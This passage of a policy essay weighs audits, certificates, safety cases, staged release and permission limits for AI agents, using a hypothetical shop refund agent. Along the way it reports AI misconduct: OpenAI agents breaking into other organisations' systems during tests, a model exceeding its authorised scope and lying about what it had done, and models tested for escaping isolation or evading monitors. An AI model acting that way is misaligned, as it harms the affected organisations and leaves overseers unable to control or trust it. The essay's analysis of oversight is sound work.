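The first layer covers deployment, so the scheme can use live data. The auditor in the third layer assesses the controls rather than the model's failure rate. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitor was operating as intended even if it was designed to watch only some of the company's agents, as OpenAI's monitors did before the attack on Hugging Face.

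Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him describing the companies as "policing each other". A clean audit therefore gives a signatory no legal protection, and a company that skips the audit violates no new rule, though it does break its promise.

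Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a self-regulation standard. One advantage is speed, since the companies could begin within weeks, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for the next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

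So the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. That could work well if the auditor helps expose weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps write the standards then partly checks its own work. The technical controls may come later still. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length, and in that quotation the companies promise only "a roadmap and timeline" for those controls by the end of December.

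### Private certificates

The laws impose almost no requirements on the refund agent, so its owner might buy a private certificate to reassure customers or the shop's insurer. She should first find out whether the certificate covers the agent or the company.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI. Auditors from certification bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) check, for example, whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for an agent. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw one if the company stops meeting the standard.

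This is of some use even without a failure rate, because a company that records its agent's mistakes and acts on them will probably run a safer agent than one that doesn't. But two certified companies could run agents with very different failure rates, and a certified company could replace its agent's model without needing a new certificate.

AIUC-1 applies to agents themselves. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), was founded to combine certification with insurance for agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. Accountants examine the client company's controls, and technical testers examine the agent and retest it every quarter.

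Quarterly retesting is better than a single test before launch because it limits how long a certificate can be based on old attacks and gives testers a chance to notice that an update has made the agent worse. The shop's agent would still handle about 18 million requests between tests. If the developer changed the agent's instructions every week, about 12 versions would go into production without being tested for certification.

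Insurance could make certificates more accurate, because an insurer loses money when it trusts a bad test. The insurer also learns from claims how often certified agents fail, which is close to the calibration study that nobody has published for trust scores. This works only if the insurer pays for those failures. If a policy excluded wrong refunds, the insurer would learn nothing about them from the shop's claims. A company that both certifies an agent and earns money from insuring it has some reason to certify more agents, as well as a reason to reject the dangerous ones.

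| Document | What somebody examines | By whom | After release | What a good result gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system, against thresholds the provider chooses | Usually the provider | Monitoring and incident reports | Access to the EU market |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model, including adversarial tests | The provider, and often outsiders under the code | Incident reports, and monitoring under the code | Evidence of compliance |
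| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | No duty to retest | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| SB 315 | The developer's compliance | An independent third party, every year | Incident reports | Compliance with the audit duty |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Internal and external auditors | Monitoring in deployment | No legal benefit |
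| AIUC-1, with SOC 2 | The agent and the company's controls | Technical testers and accountants | Tests every quarter | A private certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | A certifier such as BSI | An audit at least every year | A private certificate |

Only the first and sixth rows involve testing a finished product of the kind a shop would buy.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

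Under most of these schemes, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who gives an unwelcome verdict may lose the client, and other clients may hear about it.

California regulates payment for audits instead of banning it. SB 813 lets verification organisations charge market rates but prohibits fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 states that reasonable pay isn't a conflict of interest by itself, but it bars auditors from judging their own work and firms from assigning anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past 12 months. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules.

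These rules are sensible. The objection to paid auditors is weaker than it first appears, because somebody has to pay and companies have paid their financial auditors for decades. But the final version of AB 1405 is less strict than an earlier one in at least one respect. The earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only requires the people doing the audit to wait until it is finished, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient.

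A ban on paying for a good result also doesn't stop a company from shopping for one. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in the refund agent, independently of the others. If the shop hires one, it has a 20% chance of an undeserved clean report. If it hires all three and shows customers only the best report, the chance is

$$1 - (1-0.2)^3 \approx 49\%$$

AB 1405 wouldn't prevent this, since it doesn't require publication. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years, so the two bad reports might come out in a lawsuit, but by then the agent would already have harmed someone.

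The White House accord has fewer safeguards. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the criticism is right about the text. The companies have agreed to keep developing standards together, which could fill these gaps, but they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors.

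Evaluators can find it hard to be independent even when they aren't paid a fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to an article reproduced in the California State Senate's *In The News*. A small organisation couldn't easily have paid for that computing itself. The AI model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and a model may overlook the same things as others in its family. Neither fact shows that METR went easy on OpenAI, and its report was unflattering.

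### Access, expertise and scope

Even an independent auditor can see too little. METR, for example, could examine only the dates that OpenAI allowed. AB 1405 would require auditors to disclose such gaps but wouldn't give them a right to the missing information. The Illinois law does include requirements on auditors' access, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers can argue that broad access puts trade secrets and customers' data at risk. That is a fair reason to control how auditors use the data, but a weaker reason to let the company under audit choose which data they see.

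The number of qualified auditors is another constraint. MultiState expects the AI safety community to spend the time until 2028 building the expertise Illinois needs. Desai argues that audits need both people who understand attacks on models and people who understand corporate controls, and that neither group is qualified to judge everything. California makes registration easier for the second group, because licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's rules on reports and independence. Accountants have long experience with evidence and conflicts of interest, but much less with adversarial testing of AI agents.

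Even a careful audit can mislead people who don't know its scope. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for a broader endorsement of the system. California has tried to prevent this by requiring the state agency to announce prominently that its audit criteria don't endorse any AI system and that registering an auditor doesn't endorse the auditor. These notices will appear on the agency's website, but the shop's customers will see the certificate on the shop's own site.

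Suppliers can reasonably reply that customers won't read a 60-page report before buying a pair of shoes, and that a short certificate is better than none. But even a short certificate could correct the most likely misunderstanding by including the version of the agent that the testers examined, the date, and the main things they left out. The refund agent's certificate, for example, could include the line "not tested with photographs".

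## How regulators can weigh tests and scores

Adding "not tested with photographs" to a certificate makes it less misleading, but a regulator still has to decide whether the refund agent may go live, and on what terms. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and self-driving cars regularly make similar decisions, because the worst failures of those products are also too rare to appear in any affordable test.

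### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a lower acceptable failure rate when a failure would do more harm. These are the approximate limits in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major (such as physical distress, possibly injuries) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous (such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | 1 in 10 million |
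| Catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion |

Engineers can often calculate these rates for hardware from the records of its parts. But the FAA generally considers numbers alone "insufficient" to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the calculations are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions for extremely unlikely failures.

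The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can identify every state such a system could be in. It therefore certifies software largely based on how the developer built it. The developer has to write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work must be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm.

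The method depends on classifying the harm correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. A shop makes the same kind of assumption if it treats wrong refunds as minor because it expects staff to catch them.

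FAA guidance treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the developer can show that they are independent, and this rule would work well for AI agents. Under it, 20 copies of the refund agent running on one model would count as one system.

The comparison with aircraft software is weaker in other respects. Engineers can trace a written requirement to the code that carries it out, but nobody can trace a rule like "never pay the wrong person" to particular numbers inside a language model. Aircraft software also changes much less often than an agent's instructions. And the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, while people will try to cheat the refund agent every day.

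### Medicines

Drug regulators typically approve a medicine after trials with a few thousand patients, then monitor what happens when many more people take it. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 cases among a million users. Larger trials would lower that upper limit, but patients would wait longer for the drug.

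The United States licensed RotaShield in August 1998 to protect babies against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. But within a year of the launch, a national reporting system received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine. Later studies estimated the added risk at around one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

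Monitoring worked because every dose was the same product, so each report added to a single record. If a developer changes the refund agent every week, much of the agent's record has to be rebuilt each time. Doctors also had good reason to report a sick baby, while a customer who receives an undeserved refund has a reason not to report it.

### Self-driving cars

US manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Regulators rely on reports because demonstrating safety by test driving could take hundreds of millions of miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

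In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software.

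The recall covered every car because they all had the same fault, as copies of an AI agent would. But a company has to build each new car, while a shop can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes. A wrong refund also rarely has witnesses, unlike most crashes.

### Tests as a condition of release

The most direct proposal for AI is to forbid a system's release until it passes required tests. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, describes proposals for outside assessment that include a government body to approve AI systems before release. Such a body could stop an agent before it harmed anyone, which crash reports can't do.

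OpenAI argues for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). However, the international standards it wants would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter condition for the most powerful models. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more capable systems. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Reliable monitoring is easier to check than the rate of rare failures, because testers can deliberately make a model misbehave and see whether the monitor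 detects it.

The main difficulty with any compulsory test is choosing what it covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. Under a law that required the refund agent to pass its 3,000 tests, the agent would have been approved even if it skipped the identity check for photographs.

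### Safety cases

A regulator can instead ask the developer for a safety case, which explains why the agent is safe enough, and then look for flaws in the explanation. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could help with both company self-regulation and government regulation. The UK's AISI adopted safety cases as a research agenda in 2024 and has since produced templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out certain cyberattacks.

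Writing down the argument shows how much it depends on the tests. A claim that the refund agent can't lose the shop more than $5,000 a day in wrong refunds depends on the payment software, and the 3,000 tests hardly matter. But a claim that the agent will rarely refuse an honest customer depends almost entirely on tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders of a published safety case for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that, based on test results, Gemini lacked at least one of these.

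The reviewers found that the case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory connected to it. It covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also found no explanation of what would make the case invalid, even though its argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google would be working to improve.

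They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither failure involved deception. If a model could cause similar harm by mistake, a low score on stealth would not show that it was safe.

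Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They object that AI safety cases often argue that a finished model is safe because its developer couldn't find a problem. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the argument.

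This objection fits the shop's payment limits well, because engineers can design those in from the start. It is harder to act on for the language model itself, because nobody yet knows which training decisions reliably produce a model that won't be talked into a false refund. Regulators will therefore probably have to rely more on tests of the finished model than they do for an engine.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers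 should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

Several senior managers would review each case. Any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would make a weak case harder to push through, although all the managers would work for the company that wanted the model. The guidelines cover training, not deployment, so they would give the shop little direct evidence about its own agent.

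### Release in stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving a model from isolated research to use by employees and then by customers, with a safety review before each move. Releasing the CrowdStrike update in stages could have limited the damage. If the company had first sent it to a random 1% of those 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone had to decide whether to update the rest.

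The early stages need their own limits, since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests. OpenAI now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolated environment.

Staged release depends on noticing failures and acting on them quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the problem looks like a serious security violation and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

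The shop would receive about 8,300 requests in that hour. Paying $100 on each would cost $830,000, so the shop needs something faster, or a limit on what the agent can spend in the meantime.

The monitor needs testing too. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it "intractable" to test an AI system against every possible trigger. It recommends that testers simulate an attack with a hidden trigger, make the system fail, and check that the monitor detects it.

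The best objection to staged release is that the first customers take a risk they may not have agreed to. It is strong when failures can injure people and fairly weak for refunds, where the shop bears most of the loss. Another problem is that attackers may ignore a small trial and target the agent only once it handles enough money to be worth the effort.

### Limits on permissions

A regulator can also require limits that work even when the agent misbehaves. This follows the FAA's fail-safe principle, in which designers assume any single part will fail during a flight and make sure the aircraft survives. For the shop, the language model is the part assumed to fail. The National Academies likewise treat limiting an attacker's access as the first line of defence.

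Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. An enforced limit on its total orders would have reduced the loss whatever was wrong with the software, and setting the limit would not have required knowing the software's failure rate.

However, limits can make an agent less useful, as Progent did. A payment cap also doesn't stop the refund agent from turning away honest customers. The software that enforces a limit can have flaws too. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has said that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

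### Liability and insurance

Legislators could let companies decide how much to test, then make them pay for the harm their agents cause. The owner of the refund agent would have a good reason to learn its real failure rate, and a regulator would not have to choose a pass mark. Schemes that combine certificates with insurance, like AIUC's, are attractive for the same reason.

Insurers still have to set a price, and the tests don't help them much. The shop handles 73 million requests a year. If the agent wrongly pays $100 once in a million requests, the expected loss is $7,300 a year, but if it does so once in 1,000, the expected loss is $7.3 million. The 3,000 clean tests are consistent with either error rate, so the insurer would need live data or a firm limit on its own losses.

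Liability also works badly when victims can't tell what happened or the company can't pay. A customer whose address the agent leaked may never find out where a stalker got it, and a small shop could go bankrupt before compensating everyone. Compulsory insurance would help with the second problem but not the first.

### The cost of waiting

Every additional test delays the benefits of an agent that may be perfectly good. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Help Net Security reports that stricter security for OpenAI's research has caused significant costs and delays. This is OpenAI's account of its own sacrifices, but the costs are plausible.

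After RotaShield was withdrawn, the United States had no rotavirus vaccine for more than six years. The virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, nearly all of them in poorer countries. A vaccine with a one in 10,000 risk of a bowel blockage would probably have saved many more lives in those countries than it would have taken. The larger trials gave doctors better evidence about the safety of the next vaccines, but children died of rotavirus in the meantime.

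Regulators should therefore compare the agent with whatever it would replace. Suppose the shop's staff wrongly pay one request in 500, or 400 a day. An agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1% would wrongly pay no more than 200 a day. If regulators required ten times as many tests without a failure before release, the staff would keep making 400 wrong payments a day while the testers wrote more scenarios. This comparison relies on the 0.1% figure, which assumes that the tests match live requests.

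No amount of evidence will reduce the risk to "precisely zero", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in an essay quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. Thezvi replies that Amodei mostly asserts this, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for much more powerful systems. Both are discussing systems that could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale, for which the case for waiting is much stronger than it is for an agent issuing a $100 refund.

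### Six questions about a score

The questions below combine these practices, and no regulator has adopted them as a standard. The first three address the gaps that outsiders found in Google DeepMind's case, and the last follows the FAA's practice of asking for more when a failure would do more harm.

| Question | Answer for the refund agent | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures did the testers look for? | Payments to the wrong person, payments above $100 and leaked addresses | Give no credit for other failures |
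| Which population do the tests represent? | Attacks somebody thought of, with no photographs | Restrict the agent to similar requests, or ask for more tests |
| Which version did they test? | One model with one set of instructions and tools | Treat the result as out of date when any of these changes |
| What failure rate can they rule out, and with what confidence? | 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 0.75% if the tests came from 100 templates | Use the higher ceiling unless the owner shows that the tests were independent |
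| Who graded the runs? | A grader chosen by a firm that the owner pays | Have someone else insert known failures and count how many the grader catches |
| What happens if the score is wrong? | Up to $100 lost per refund, but no limit on the total | Require a daily limit before release |

A regulator can sensibly start with the last question, because its answer determines how strong the evidence on the others needs to be. If a wrong score could cost the shop at most $5,000 a day, fairly rough evidence is acceptable. If the agent could publish every customer's address, 3,000 tests are far too few, and the regulator should ask why the agent can read all the addresses.

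A bad score can justify rejecting an agent even when tests don't show how often it would misbehave in production. The blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview about OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model exceeded its authorised scope and, in tests, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. OpenAI didn't need to know how often this would happen to customers, because the new model was worse than one it already had.

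A good score can help a regulator choose between agents and decide how many customers the first stage of a rollout should include. It can't prove that a failure will never happen, so it shouldn't protect a company from every later legal claim. A court hearing a case about a leaked address needs to know whether the tests covered leaks and what the company did when it first learned of one.

### Conditions for the refund agent

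A regulator using these answers might let the agent handle a random 1% of requests that contain no photographs, up to 2,000 a day. The payment software would cap each refund at $100 and pay only the card used for the order. It would also limit all copies of the agent to a combined $5,000 in refunds a day, after which staff would take over. Even if every refund were wrong, the shop would lose no more than $5,000 a day.

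The test results help set the size of this first stage. With a failure rate ceiling of 0.75%, the agent could fail up to 15 times a day, which staff could find and correct. At full volume, the same ceiling would allow up to 1,500 failures a day.

Staff would check what happened to every request in the first stage. At three minutes each, that would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 people. After 15 days and 30,000 requests without a failure, the ceiling would fall to 0.01%. This is much better evidence than the original tests because it comes from real customers. Managers should also add some deliberately wrong refunds to test whether staff catch them. If staff caught 45 out of 50, the ceiling would rise to about 0.011%.

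The owner should choose the stopping rule before launch, when she has no results to explain away. One leaked address might stop the agent immediately, while wrong refunds would stop it if they reached seven in a day. Suppose she can tolerate a failure rate of 0.1%:

| True rate of wrong refunds | Expected per day | Chance of reaching seven on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 6 | 39% |
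| 1% | 20 | Over 99.9% |

An acceptable agent would have about a 7% chance of being stopped unnecessarily at some point in the 15 days. One that failed 1% of the time would usually reach the limit within about eight hours. Because the agent also works overnight, the pause should be automatic if nobody answers the alert. IT之家 reports that OpenAI recommends this for training runs.

If the first stage went well, the agent could move to 10% of requests. Staff couldn't check all 20,000 a day, but they could still check 2,000 chosen at random. Another 15 days without a failure would bring the ceiling down to 0.005%, or ten failures a day at full volume. The daily limit on refunds would have to rise with the traffic, so the regulator should approve each increase separately. Staff would also need to keep checking after full release, when the agent would be a more attractive target for fraud.

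An agent that changes every week would never complete a 15-day stage, so the regulator could agree with the developer in advance what evidence each kind of change needs. After a small change to the wording of the agent's instructions, the developer might rerun the old tests and compare the two versions. Switching to a new model or adding a tool for reading photographs would send the agent back to 1%. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar policy, under which OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk.

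Small changes can add up, so the agent should also go back to handling 1% of requests every few months, even if no single change required it. During each trial, the last approved version could handle the other 99%, and take over the remaining 1% if the new version met its stopping rule.
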